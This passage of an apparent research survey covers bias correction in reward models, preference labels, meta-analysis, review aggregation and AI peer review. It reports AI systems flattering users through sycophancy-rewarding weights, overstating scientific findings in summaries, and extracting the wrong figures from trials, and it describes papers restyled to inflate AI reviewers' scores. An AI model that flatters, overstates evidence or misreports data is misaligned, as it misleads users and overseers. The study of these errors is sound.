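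All of these methods need a list of suspected biases. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to do without one. It trains a language model to propose reasons why a reward model scored one answer above another. It then tests each reason by adding the feature it names to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one, to see whether the scores change as predicted. This can uncover biases that nobody had thought of. But once there is evidence about which features the model rewards, someone or something still has to pick out the ones that seem unrelated to real quality before retraining it.

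The decision can instead come from a constitution, a document that sets out how an AI system should behave. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) turned the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, and used 89 of them in its experiments. AI models scored answers on each criterion and also ranked the answers, and the researchers fitted the weights that best predicted the rankings from the scores. The reward is a weighted sum of the scores, so anyone can see what it encourages by reading the weights.

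For Gemma, one of the three models the researchers used, the weight on sycophancy was positive, even though Gemma had ranked the answers using a constitution that discourages sycophancy. Nobody would have seen this in an ordinary reward model, but here the researchers could see the weight and replace it with a penalty. They then asked the trained models to rate a text, telling them in one case that the user liked it and in another that the user disliked it. A stronger penalty substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings, including for kinds of text that were not in the training data.

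Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a version with sign constraints, in which desirable behaviors could not have a negative weight and undesirable ones could not have a positive weight. The constitution sets the direction of each behavior's influence, and the rankings determine only its size. This approach assumes that each behavior is good or bad in general, and that the AI can score it accurately. A bias that the criteria leave out can still affect the reward. The experiments also selected from a fixed set of answers, so they don't show how far a chatbot trained to maximize the reward would exploit its weaknesses.

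### When the human label is the standard

Some corrections instead treat human labels as the truth and adjust for errors in AI labels. AI labels are cheap, so Xia and colleagues combine many of them with a few human ones. They measure how much the AI and human labels differ on the pairs that have both, then subtract that difference from the result for the large set. They also reweight the pairs if the two sets contain different kinds of answers.

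For example, an AI judge might pick the more flattering answer in 80% of 10,000 pairs. On 500 similar pairs that people have also labeled, the judge picks it 80% of the time and people 50%. The correction subtracts this 30-point difference, so the estimate for the large set becomes 50%. The method removes any systematic difference between the judge and the people, so nobody has to identify flattery as a bias first.

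The correction removes the difference between AI and human preferences even when the AI is right. If users pick flattering answers 65% of the time and a careful AI judge picks them 45% of the time, the correction restores the users' preference for flattery. Xia and colleagues define bias as departure from human preferences, so by their definition this is a success. Their method suits developers who want to match people's choices, but it doesn't help those who doubt the choices. For those developers, a method like Horter's has the opposite weakness, because the AI detector's judgment overrides the annotator's.

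### Why choices alone cannot separate values from errors

Every method so far has needed some outside standard, for a mathematical reason. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that a person's behavior, however much we observe, doesn't determine which part reflects her values and which her errors.

Take an annotator who chooses the flattering answer in 80% of otherwise equal pairs. In the formula with β, this fixes only the product of β and the flattering answer's lead, which must be 1.39. Very different people fit:

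| Explanation | β | Flattering answer's lead in her own values |
|---|---|---|
| She likes flattery and chooses fairly reliably | 1 | +1.39 |
| She likes flattery more but chooses carelessly | 0.5 | +2.77 |
| She dislikes flattery and tends to choose what she dislikes | −1 | −1.39 |

The third explanation is absurd, but the votes don't rule it out. A more realistic explanation adds a term for bias. In it, she slightly prefers frank answers, which puts the flattering one 0.5 behind, but her weakness for praise adds 1.89, so the total is again 1.39.

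Randomly varying order or bold text can show how much each affects votes, and a similar experiment with flattery could measure how much praise changes this annotator's choices. But the experiment only provides more examples of her behavior, which each explanation can account for, so it doesn't show whether she would call the influence of praise a mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't infer what a person wants from her choices by taking the simplest theory, as scientists often do when several theories fit the data equally well. The theory that she wants exactly what she chooses is about as simple as an explanation can be, since it needs no description of her errors. A true account would have to describe both her values and her particular weaknesses, so it would usually be more complicated, and preferring simplicity would lead us to conclude that nobody ever makes a mistake.

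### Assumptions, richer feedback and better questions

The theorem applies to someone who starts with no assumptions about people, but everyone starts with some. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need normative assumptions, which specify what counts as a value and what counts as an error. Some of these are hardly controversial. If we assume that nobody cares which answer appears on the left, then an effect of order is an error. If we assume that people who ask a factual question want a true answer, then the method of Horter and colleagues has a standard to use. They also cite earlier research that estimated people's values better by modeling the structure of their irrationality than by assuming perfect rationality.

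The assumption needed to correct for flattery is harder to state in general. A writer who asks whether a manuscript is ready for publishers presumably wants an honest opinion, but someone who shares a poem written for a dead parent may not. A single correction for all flattering answers would suit the writer but misjudge what the person sharing the poem wants.

Richer feedback can help tell them apart. A developer could ask annotators for their reasons, ask users what kind of answer they want before they see one, or ask a week later whether the advice was useful. These replies are behavior too, so the theorem still applies, and we have to assume that people report their wishes honestly or judge advice better after they have seen its results. But most people would accept these assumptions more readily than the assumption that every click shows what someone values.

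The answers may also conflict. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which people's preferences during conversations with AI differed from those they had stated in an earlier survey. If a user says she wants frank criticism and then gives it a thumbs-down, the developer has more information but still has to decide which response counts.

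Rodemann and colleagues also discuss better ways to ask annotators for their preferences. Most people agree that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, yet their actual choices often break this rule, especially when there are many options. One remedy is to work out after each answer which comparisons follow from the rule and never ask about them. The final ranking is then consistent, and the annotator has fewer questions to answer. But this consistency is not evidence that the ranking is accurate. If flattery led her to choose A over B, and she then chooses B over C, the method infers from the mistaken choice that she prefers A to C and gives her no chance to contradict it.

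Rodemann and colleagues argue more broadly against training AI, before its release, to match observed human behavior, which includes most training on preference labels. The people who supply labels differ from the population that will use the system. Some tend to agree with whatever they read, or to favor the first or last option. Earlier AI answers may have shaped their preferences, so the training data partly reflects previous training. None of these problems shrinks as the dataset grows. Developers who make no explicit assumptions about their sample are, in effect, making the strongest one, that the sample is good enough as it stands. Where possible, Rodemann and colleagues would prefer that developers train AI on stated principles instead, or examine and adjust it after training.

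Their own experiment supports this only in part. They compared two ways for the language model GPT-2 XL to choose words. The first scored higher on similarity to human writing, 87.2 to 82.8, and the second scored higher on a measure based on coherence and variety. Among human readers, 66% preferred the second method's text for coherence and 59% for fluency. So a system that imitates how people write doesn't necessarily produce what people like to read. But the researchers decided which method was better by asking people which text they preferred, and that is what a preference label records.

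Rodemann and colleagues also present arguments against their position. Training on human preferences has worked well in practice. It let InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, adapt to what a particular group of people wanted, and it has allowed smaller models to match larger ones on tasks such as summarizing text. Principles, meanwhile, rarely specify how much each consideration should count. Anthropic's constitution includes both helpfulness and the avoidance of harm, and when Gaebler and colleagues increased the weight on helpfulness, their models became both more helpful and more harmful. A developer who gives up preference labels because they contain errors still needs some way to set that balance.

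## Correcting biased studies in scientific synthesis

The case for correction is strongest in science, because people mostly agree on what a summary should estimate. Someone who pools ten trials of a painkiller wants to know how much it relieves pain, not how much relief the ten teams reported. If the published trials exaggerate the benefit, a summary that repeats them may lead doctors to prescribe a drug that hardly works. Researchers in this field therefore disagree less about whether to correct than about whether the corrections work.

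Publication bias is the tendency for statistically significant results to be published more often than others. A result is usually called significant if the estimate is at least about two standard errors from zero, where the standard error is the typical chance error in a study's estimate. R-bloggers' *Correcting bias in meta-analyses* cites research in which more than 90% of published tests in psychology and psychiatry were significant, although the average study had about a 35% chance of detecting a real effect. Taken at face value, these figures imply that a significant result is about 17 times as likely to be published as a non-significant one. Part of the gap between 35% and 90% probably comes from p-hacking, which means trying different analyses or collecting more data until a result becomes significant.

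Even when no studies are missing, flaws in the studies themselves can mislead. Risk of bias is a reviewer's judgment of how likely it is that a study's design or conduct distorted its result. For randomized trials, the medical review organization Cochrane has a tool, RoB 2, with 22 questions about randomization, departures from the planned treatment, missing data, measurement and selective reporting. *ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) reports assessments of 521 trials in children. Only 64 had a low overall risk of bias, so a synthesis that excluded the rest would lose 88% of the trials.

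A third term, small-study effects, refers to the tendency of smaller studies to report larger effects. Publication bias produces this pattern because a small study needs a large estimate to reach significance. Most corrections for publication bias rely on such patterns in the published results, since nobody can count the unpublished studies.

### Working out what is missing

Suppose three trials of a therapy report these effects, in standard deviations:

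| Participants | Effect | Standard error | Weight (1 / standard error²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 11 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 25 |
| 400 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 100 |

A standard meta-analysis gives precise studies more weight. The weighted average here is 0.27, with a standard error of 0.09, so the therapy seems to work.

Trim-and-fill is the most popular correction, according to *Publication bias examined in meta-analyses from psychology and medicine*. It starts from a funnel plot, a graph of each study's effect against its precision. Without bias, the studies should scatter evenly around the average, with the small ones spread more widely. If one side has too many, the method trims the most extreme studies from that side, finds the center of the rest, and restores the trimmed studies along with an invented mirror image of each. In the example, it trims the two smaller trials, which leaves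 a center of 0.2. It then restores them and adds imaginary trials with effects of −0.2 and 0, which makes the new average 0.20. The estimate can't go much lower because the method takes the largest trial as its center, and that trial may also be inflated.

Another method is regression on the standard error, which fits a line through the results:

effect = a + b × standard error.

The intercept, a, is the predicted result of a study so large that it has no chance error. The three trials lie exactly on a line with a = 0 and b = 2, so the corrected effect is zero.

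The straight line makes sense if the therapy does nothing and journals accept only significant results in its favor. Journals then publish a trial with a standard error of 0.3 only if its estimate is at least 0.59, and one with a standard error of 0.1 only if its estimate is at least 0.20, so the exaggeration grows in proportion to the standard error. If the therapy does work, large trials get published anyway and need little correction. A curve based on the squared standard error fits that case better, and here it gives an estimate of 0.15. *Robust Bayesian meta‐analysis* (Bartoš, Maier and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure, PET-PEESE, which tests whether the straight line's intercept differs from zero. If it does, the analyst reports the curve's estimate, and if not, the line's.

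The three trials therefore support estimates of 0.27, 0.20, 0.15 or 0, depending on the method. The intercept of zero has a standard error of 0.20, more than twice that of the plain average. Its 95% range runs from −0.40 to 0.40, which includes the uncorrected estimate.

Selection models estimate how much more likely significant results are to be published than non-significant ones, then give more weight to the kind less likely to be published. Suppose 40 significant studies average 0.5 and 10 non-significant studies of the same size average 0.1, for an overall average of 0.42. If significant results are five times as likely to be published, the 10 non-significant studies represent 50, and the corrected average is 0.28. In practice, the ratio is unknown, and the model has to infer it from the distribution of published results, usually by assuming that the true effects follow a bell curve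 and that publication depends only on whether a result passes certain significance thresholds. The three trials above would provide almost no information for estimating the ratio, because all of them are just barely significant.

### The same pattern with nothing missing

Now suppose that no trial is missing. The 44 participants in the smallest trial each had six sessions with a therapist, those in the middle trial had four, and the 400 in the largest had two, because therapists are expensive. Each session adds 0.1 to the effect. The three results are again 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, but this time all are correct. The regression still gives zero, which would be wrong for all three treatments.

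This is another identifiability problem. A reviewer can't tell from three trials whether the small ones exaggerated the effect or gave a stronger treatment, and 300 trials with the same link between trial size and number of sessions wouldn't help. The reviewer needs other information, such as the number of sessions in each trial, a public register that lists unpublished trials, or a new large trial with six sessions.

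Some researchers acknowledge this ambiguity when they report a correction. *Critical thinking skills of Chinese students*, a recent meta-analysis, gives an average effect of 0.462 before trim-and-fill and 0.371 after it. Differences between the studies, rather than chance, accounted for 98.4% of the variation in their results. The researchers therefore warn that these differences may partly explain the lopsided funnel plot, and that the plot alone is not enough to infer publication bias.

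### Replications as an outside standard

Psychology has an unusually good way to check these corrections. In a multi-laboratory replication, many teams run the same experiment under a preregistered plan, and the results are published whatever they are. *Comparing Meta-Analyses and Pre-Registered Multiple Labs Replication Projects* (Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson, 2019) compares such replications with meta-analyses on the same topics. In the later version, which covers 15 topics, the two estimates differed significantly for 12, and the meta-analyses' effects were almost three times as large on average. Three correction methods did not substantially improve the meta-analyses' estimates.

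Bartoš and colleagues repeated the comparison with more methods, including their own, RoBMA. It combines 36 models, some with selection, some with regression and some without publication bias, and weights each by how well it predicts the data. The table counts as an effect any result that was significant or, for RoBMA, that had strong support:

| Method | Average effect, as a multiple of the replications' average | Typical error on one topic | False alarms where the replication found no effect | Misses where the replication found one |
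|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.59 | 0.310 | 7 of 7 | 0 of 8 |
| Trim-and-fill | 2.32 | 0.259 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 8 |
| Selection model | 2.19 | 0.245 | 5 of 7 | 1 of 8 |
| PET-PEESE | 1.31 | 0.256 | 1 of 7 | 4 of 8 |
| RoBMA | 1.16 | 0.164 | 1 of 7 | 0 of 8 |

PET-PEESE removed most of the average exaggeration but was hardly more accurate than trim-and-fill on a single topic. This is because, compared with no correction, it cut the bias from 0.26 to 0.05 but raised the spread of the errors from 0.17 to 0.25. The correction therefore helps a lot when averaging over many topics, but much less when estimating the effect of one therapy. PET-PEESE also missed half of the effects that the replications found.

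RoBMA did best, but its developers ran the test, which covered only 15 topics. Its error rates were low partly because it gave no firm conclusion on 12 of them. That may be the right result when the published studies can't settle a question.

Judging a correction by whether it brings a meta-analysis down to the replication's result treats the replication as the truth. Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, object to this assumption because a remaining gap could mean either that the correction is weak or that the two measured different things. To investigate, they applied the harshest possible correction for bias towards significant results, discarding every significant result in the expected direction and averaging the rest. They could do this for 13 of the topics on which the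 meta-analysis had the larger effect, and it reduced the average effect from 0.39 to 0.17. For 8 of the 13, the remaining studies still showed a larger effect than the replication.

Lewis and colleagues suspect that small details of method explain part of the gap. One original experiment asked British non-Muslim students to imagine meeting a British Muslim. In the replication, 34 of 35 sites kept Muslims as the other group, although prejudice against Muslims probably differs across the nine countries involved. In another case, two of the researchers tried to replicate a finding on how people learn categories and at first got an effect of 0.17, compared with 1.49 in the original. After they removed several minor differences between their design and the original, the effect rose to 0.71.

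Their harshest correction, however, assumes that publication depends only on whether a result is significant and in the expected direction. If researchers also drop embarrassing negative results and keep those that narrowly miss significance, even the non-significant studies in print are too favorable. Bartoš and colleagues suggest that violations of such assumptions explain why selection models do well in simulations but correct too little on real data.

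Both sides' evidence suggests that the published studies exaggerate effects but still have some value. Lewis and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the meta-analyses' and the replications' estimates. Their best-fitting line predicts a replication's effect by multiplying the meta-analysis's estimate by 0.80 and subtracting 0.18, so 0.42 becomes about 0.16. This crude correction rests on 15 topics in psychology and might fail elsewhere, but it shows how an outside standard can help estimate the size of a bias even when its cause is unsettled.

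### Why no single correction wins

Simulations can test corrections against a known answer, because the researcher sets the true effect and then adds the bias. In 2019 simulations by Carter and colleagues, as described on R-bloggers, the uncorrected average outperformed every correction when there was no publication bias, even with some p-hacking. With publication bias, the uncorrected average and trim-and-fill nearly always produced false positives when there was no true effect. The best method therefore depends on how much publication bias there is, which the analyst doesn't know.

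A correction can also overshoot badly. Carter and colleagues had found that p-hacking slightly lowered PET-PEESE's estimates. Replication Index's *Beyond Carter et al. (2019)* (2025) argues that the Carter team's simulations assumed unrealistic sample sizes, and reports that p-hacking in small samples can make the straight-line regression estimate a true effect of 0.2 as −0.4, so that a mildly helpful treatment appears harmful. When all the studies are small, the analyst has to extend the line far beyond the data to reach a standard error of zero, so a modest error in its slope becomes a large error in the estimate. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, found that PET-PEESE also does worse when a field has many more small studies than large ones, or the reverse, as is probably common in real meta-analyses.

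PET-PEESE also anticipated the failure to replicate ego depletion, the idea that using willpower leaves people with less of it, according to *Reducing the biases of the conventional meta-analysis of correlations*. A conventional meta-analysis gave an effect of about 0.6. A corrected analysis and credible replications suggest less than 0.1, according to Replication Index's *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025). *Reducing the biases* also argues that PET-PEESE effectively removes publication bias under the conditions typical of correlational studies in psychology.

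Medicine often has too little data to detect or correct publication bias reliably. *Publication bias examined in meta-analyses from psychology and medicine* reports that the median meta-analysis in Cochrane's database contains three effects. Tests for publication bias therefore usually have little chance of detecting it. Bartoš and colleagues cite evidence that PET-PEESE, a correction method, is especially unreliable with ten studies or fewer.

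### What AI systems do about biased studies

The AI agents that Taherinezhad and colleagues built run several of these checks automatically. In their meta-analysis of AI persuasion, a test for small-study effects was positive (p = 0.006), as it was in the human team's version (p = 0.018). The agents still used the uncorrected average, 0.143, as their main estimate. They also recalculated it with each study left out in turn and got between 0.13 and 0.16. This second check shows that no single study drives the result, but it can't detect a bias that most of the studies share.

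The agents may have added their own selection bias. They judged 19 studies eligible but used only eight, because the rest lacked statistics that the system could extract and convert. Researchers often describe a disappointing result in a few words and report a successful one in full. If that happened in the unused studies, dropping them would raise the average, as publication bias does.

*MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further by grading how much confidence the evidence deserves. It applies GRADE, a widely used system that rates the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. For randomized trials, the rating starts at high and falls for problems in five areas: risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision and publication bias. A language model judges all of these except imprecision, which an ordinary program judges by fixed rules.

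The program also limits how far the overall rating can fall. Suppose the model finds a serious risk of bias, which lowers the rating by one level, and a borderline case of publication bias, which lowers it by one level or not at all. The rating must then drop by one or two levels, to moderate or low. The model chooses between them based on whether the two problems come from the same flaw, which should count only once.

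On 100 analyses from published reviews, MetaRigor matched human annotators on 80.2% of the separate judgments but only 55% of the overall reductions, and its average error was 0.41 of a level. The best general-purpose agent tested matched 45% of the overall reductions. The two annotators had agreed on 94.5% of their judgments before discussing them, so vague standards don't seem to explain most of MetaRigor's errors. MetaRigor also identified 9 of 13 trial results with a high risk of bias, but only 2 when the model, rather than the program, applied the scoring rules.

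Earlier models erred in the other direction. When Chintalapati and colleagues tested four on 245 trials that experts had assessed by hand, the models tended to choose answers that implied a high risk of bias, or to say that a report lacked information it contained. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. An aggregator that discounted studies based on these ratings would penalize good trials along with bad ones. The human standard is uncertain here too. When two experts assessed the same 20 reports with AI assistance, their agreement was 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

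Retracted studies are easier to handle than weak ones because an AI research assistant can check a list of retractions and exclude them without estimating a bias. It has to repeat the check, since a journal may retract a paper years after a synthesis has used it.

None of these corrections helps if the numbers are wrong. In one test by Xie, Li and colleagues, a general-purpose agent had to report deaths within 90 days in a stroke trial, which were 68 of 177 patients with the treatment and 71 of 171 without it. It reported deaths in hospital instead, 42 of 178 and 44 of 174. Both pairs of numbers are in the published evidence, so a check only for invented figures would miss the error.

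Tan and D'Souza's *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* (February 2026) found that two language models almost never extracted a complete record linking the right variables, method and effect size. By November, MetaRigor was extracting 87% of results completely and correctly. But unlike those models, MetaRigor was given the comparison, outcome and time point to look for, so the gap doesn't measure progress alone.

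### Summaries that claim more than the studies found

A language model can undo careful grading of evidence by overstating the result in its summary. Suppose a trial finds that a drug reduced pain in 200 adults over six weeks. If the model summarizes this as "The drug reduces pain," it leaves out who was studied, for how long, and any doubt about whether the result applies to others.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this kind of overgeneralization in almost 5,000 summaries that ten leading language models wrote of abstracts and articles from top journals. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports that up to 73% of the summaries contained inaccurate conclusions, depending on the model. When Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI and human summaries of the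 same articles, the odds of a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

The figure of 4.85 is an odds ratio, so it doesn't mean that AI summaries were nearly five times more likely to overgeneralize, as both the researchers and Healthcare in Europe describe it. If 20% of human summaries overgeneralized, an odds ratio of 4.85 would imply that 55% of AI summaries did, which is less than three times the rate. An odds ratio is close to a ratio of probabilities only when the error is rare.

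Peters reports that asking a chatbot to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse, and that newer models tended to do worse than older ones. All ten models in the study are old by the standards of late 2026, so neither result is much evidence about current systems' error rate. Jung and colleagues' 2026 comparison with Cochrane reviews is more recent, but it measured correctness and coverage, and a summary can do well on both while stating a finding too broadly.

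The effect on readers also depends on how they interpret an unqualified claim. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli et al., 2025) found that laypeople, scientists and language models differ in how they interpret statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", which don't specify how many people benefit. A scientist may therefore write a sentence that colleagues read cautiously, and a model may repeat it to a patient who thinks it applies to nearly everyone.

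Developers can correct this error the same way they can correct review summaries that underreport complaints, by comparing the summary with its source. In scientific synthesis, they have to check that the population, outcome and certainty match.

### How researchers keep corrections in check

Because the methods disagree, an analyst who tries several and reports one can get almost any answer. Bartoš and colleagues illustrate this with nine experiments from 2011 that claimed people can sense future events. They measured the evidence with a Bayes factor, which compares how well models with and without an effect predict the data:

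| Corrections included in the analysis | Estimated effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two selection models | 0.149 | 98 to 1 for precognition |
| Six selection models | 0.097 | 1.9 to 1 for precognition |
| Regression only | 0.013 | 4.4 to 1 against |
| Six selection models and regression | 0.038 | 2.1 to 1 against |

The ordinary straight-line regression gave −0.182, a significant result in the opposite direction to the one predicted. All of these analyses correct for publication bias, and a believer and a skeptic could each choose a different one in good conscience. Most readers trust the lower estimates because precognition contradicts so much else that is known, but they would have no such knowledge to guide them when judging a new therapy.

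Researchers therefore try to choose the method before they see the result. Under Cochrane's guidance, which Xie, Li and colleagues follow, reviewers specify the comparisons, outcomes and time points in advance, along with a rule for choosing among several suitable results from the same study. This matters more with AI agents. A full run of Taherinezhad and colleagues' system took about half an hour and cost about $1.50, so someone could try 20 different plans for $30 and publish whichever gave the most convenient result. The system writes a plan before it searches and records every later decision, but the record of one run doesn't include the other 19, so the user would have to register the plan publicly before running it.

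Reviewers normally still report the uncorrected estimate. Carter and colleagues recommended that psychologists report results from several methods, consider when each method fails, and explain how the conclusion would change under the most plausible conditions, an approach called sensitivity analysis. If an effect stays between 0.3 and 0.4 under every reasonable method, the choice of correction hardly matters. If it ranges from 0 to 0.3, as with the three trials, readers learn that the conclusion depends on an assumption.

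Replication Index criticizes analyses that list estimates because they often end without a clear conclusion, and proposes that researchers check each method's assumptions and discard methods whose assumptions don't fit the data. Bartoš and colleagues prefer one weighted average of many models. Both proposals still require someone to decide which assumptions to check or which models to include, so they work best when researchers make those decisions beforehand too.

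GRADE avoids some of the difficulty because it doesn't change the estimate. A reviewer who suspects publication bias can leave the estimate at 0.27 and lower the certainty rating from high to moderate. This requires only good reason to suspect the bias, whereas subtracting it would require knowing its size. Because the median Cochrane meta-analysis has three effects, lowering the rating may be the only honest correction available for many medical questions. But it doesn't help a reader who remembers the estimate and forgets the rating.

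### What carries over to reviews and votes

Shops and AI arenas could adopt several of these habits with little effort. An arena could publish its formula for style control before collecting votes, so that nobody could suspect its staff of choosing the version that favored a particular company. Zilinskas and colleagues already recommend that rankings show the uncorrected result beside the corrected one. Dai and colleagues did a sensitivity analysis of restaurant ratings by calculating their adjusted average under two explanations for the decline.

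The harshest correction is also useful for product reviews. Suppose a kettle has 100 reviews that average 4.51 stars, and 30 of them are 5-star reviews from accounts that have never reviewed anything else. Nobody knows how many of the 30 are fake, but without any of them the average is 4.30. If a rival kettle has a trustworthy average of 4.1, a shopper can choose the first kettle without knowing how many are fake. If the rival averages 4.4, the choice depends on that number. The shop can report both averages for the first kettle without accusing any customer of lying.

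A summary could state that customers praise a kettle's durability but that most of them wrote within a week of buying it. This is similar to indirect evidence in GRADE, and identifying it requires only the purchase and review dates. Assigning an overall grade of "low certainty" would take more work, because it would require agreed rules for reviews and people or AI systems that apply them consistently. Medical researchers have worked on such rules for years, and the results for RoB 2 and MetaRigor suggest that applying them is still difficult.

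The outside standard is the hardest part to copy, because a laboratory can repeat an experiment to estimate an effect, but no experiment can show how much people ought to enjoy a film. A shop can still copy the design of a replication. It could ask randomly chosen buyers for their ratings before they see anyone else's, and commit to publishing the average whatever it is. If nearly all of them answered, the average would be free of conformity and of the bias from hearing only from people who chose to write.

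## Who may choose the correction

Evidence of a bias does not by itself give anyone the right to correct it. Suppose a hotel owner proves that conformity among reviewers has raised a rival's average by 0.3 stars. No review site should let her edit the rival's rating, even if her calculation is perfect. She would also need standing, meaning a recognized right to make the change. Whether anyone has standing depends on who gains or loses from the correction and on what those people have accepted.

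### Who has a claim

People who write evaluations can fairly object if an aggregator misquotes them, for example by reporting that a guest loved a room she called "fine." They have a weaker claim against reweighting. Voters have a right to equal power over an election's result, but a review is closer to testimony, and witnesses have no right to be believed equally. A site that gives a review half weight because it is six years old does the reviewer no obvious wrong, unless the site had promised to count everyone equally. Preference labels fall somewhere between testimony and votes, because they are evidence of which answers people like but also help decide how a chatbot will treat millions of others.

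Readers rely on the result and usually can't check it. They have an interest in its accuracy, but also in knowing whether it reports the evaluations as given or corrects them. A secret correction can make the result more accurate while misleading readers about whether it was corrected.

Those being rated have money at stake. The economist Michael Luca estimated that an extra star on Yelp raised a restaurant's revenue by 5% to 9%. At that rate, a quarter-star correction would change revenue by roughly 1% to 2%. A restaurant can reasonably demand that the site fix its own mistakes and apply the same rules to competitors, but the restaurant has no claim to a flattering rating.

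The operator (the company or institution that runs the aggregator) has the data, pays for the system, and is often the only party that can make a correction. It may also profit from the result. For example, Amazon summarizes reviews of both its own products and other sellers' products, and an AI company that trains on thumbs-up ratings earns more if users keep coming back.

An operator can mislead people even if every correction it makes is sound, because it also chooses which biases to correct. Suppose conformity raises a blender's average rating by 0.3 stars and unusually harsh reviewers lower it by 0.2, so the rating is 0.1 stars too high. If the shop selling it corrects only for the harsh reviewers, the rating will be 0.3 stars too high and the shop will sell more blenders.

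### Making people better informed without asking them

Some philosophers argue that it can be right to control what information people get in order to make their beliefs more accurate. Alvin Goldman named this practice epistemic paternalism in a 1991 article. One of his main examples is that American judges keep some evidence from juries, such as a defendant's earlier crimes, because jurors might give it too much weight. More information usually helps people reach the truth, but it can make them less accurate if they predictably misuse it.

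Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defended epistemic paternalism in a 2013 book, defining it as interfering with someone's inquiry, without consulting her, to make her better informed. He argues that voluntary help is often not enough, because people overestimate their own judgment and see bias more easily in others than in themselves. Those who most need a correction may be the least likely to ask for one. Most of the students in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment, for example, denied that their liking for the lecturer had affected their other ratings.

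Ahlstrom-Vij approves of such interference only if, roughly, the evidence makes it very likely that some people will end up better informed and nobody worse informed, and other considerations, such as fairness, don't count against it. A secret correction fails the first condition if it leads readers who already discount ratings to subtract the bias twice. An open correction can pass, and it is hardly paternalistic if readers can easily see the original number. The philosophical defense therefore matters mainly for corrections that people don't know about or can't avoid.

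One objection to correction is that adults are entitled to weigh evidence for themselves, even badly. A defender can reply that readers of a summary have already handed over that task, because nobody reads 10,000 reviews. But asking someone else to read the reviews doesn't necessarily mean letting them decide which ones count. Someone who asked a friend to read the reviews and report back would be annoyed if the friend left out every customer he considered foolish. A site can answer much of this objection by making the original reviews easy to find, or by asking readers once whether they want it to remove known biases.

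A difference in incentives also weakens the comparison with courts. A judge who excludes evidence earns nothing from the verdict, while a shop that plays down complaints may sell more blenders. Goldman thought that the case for controlling information depends partly on who controls it, by what criterion, and whether the audience can get it elsewhere. The conflict of interest is an objection to particular operators more than to correction itself. An operator can answer it by letting someone else choose the correction, or by committing to a rule before it knows which products the rule will help.

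The remaining objection is that experts make mistakes too. *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* (Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues) argues that AI assistance in peer review should be compared with the actual record of human reviewers, not with an ideal. That record is poor. Reviewers' agreement averages about 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and in one experiment they found on average only two of the eight weaknesses researchers had planted in a paper. By the same reasoning, a correction to star ratings can be imperfect and still be better than the plain average. But a mistake in a correction reaches everyone who uses the site, unlike an individual reviewer's mistake.

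### One error in place of many

When people judge separately, some of their mistakes cancel out. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, argue that conferences would lose this benefit if AI systems wrote the reviews, because models trained on similar data tend to repeat similar mistakes across reviews.

AI reviewers could be better one by one and still worse as a group. Suppose human reviewers' errors have a spread of 1.5 points and are independent, while AI reviewers' errors have a spread of only 1 point but a correlation of 0.8:

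| Number of reviewers | Error in the human average | Error in the AI average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

Real AI reviewers agree with one another more than they agree with human reviewers. In Baumann and colleagues' study of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large AI conference, AI scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. This doesn't prove that the models share a bias, because accurate reviewers would also agree with one another, and human scores are noisy. Among the 8,015 papers that had both kinds of review, the average human score was higher for an accepted paper than for a rejected one about 82% of the time, compared with about 71% for the average AI score. But people made those decisions after reading the reviews, so the result partly reflects whose opinion they trusted.

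The evidence on manipulation is more direct. Baumann and colleagues told a language model to rewrite 60 papers without new experiments. This cost about $0.25 per paper and changed mostly style, yet it raised the AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on a 10-point scale. The rewritten papers also became more alike. Authors can reuse a trick that works on a widely used model wherever that model reviews papers, whereas learning to please one human reviewer helps them little with the next.

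The argument that errors cancel applies only to noise. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite a study of a computer science conference whose reviewers could see the authors' names. The odds of a favorable recommendation were 1.63 times as high for papers by famous authors, 1.58 times for papers from prestigious universities and 2.10 times for papers from prestigious companies. Adding reviewers would not have removed this bias, because the reviewers shared it. A correction would replace one correlated error with another, hopefully smaller one. Baumann and colleagues reply that nobody can show the new error is smaller, because there is no agreed measure of a paper's quality. Hiding the authors' names avoids that problem, as randomizing the order does for position bias.

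The same concern applies when many sites adopt one correction. If ten hotel sites estimate the inflation in their ratings separately, a hotel that one of them treats too harshly may do better on the others, and a traveler who compares sites will see the disagreement. But if all ten use the same model, they will make the same mistake, and travelers will take their agreement as confirmation.

### Rules that favor some of those ranked

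An operator can also influence a ranking through rules outside the formula. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Arena's rankings of AI models, using data on about 2 million votes between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model on Arena and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

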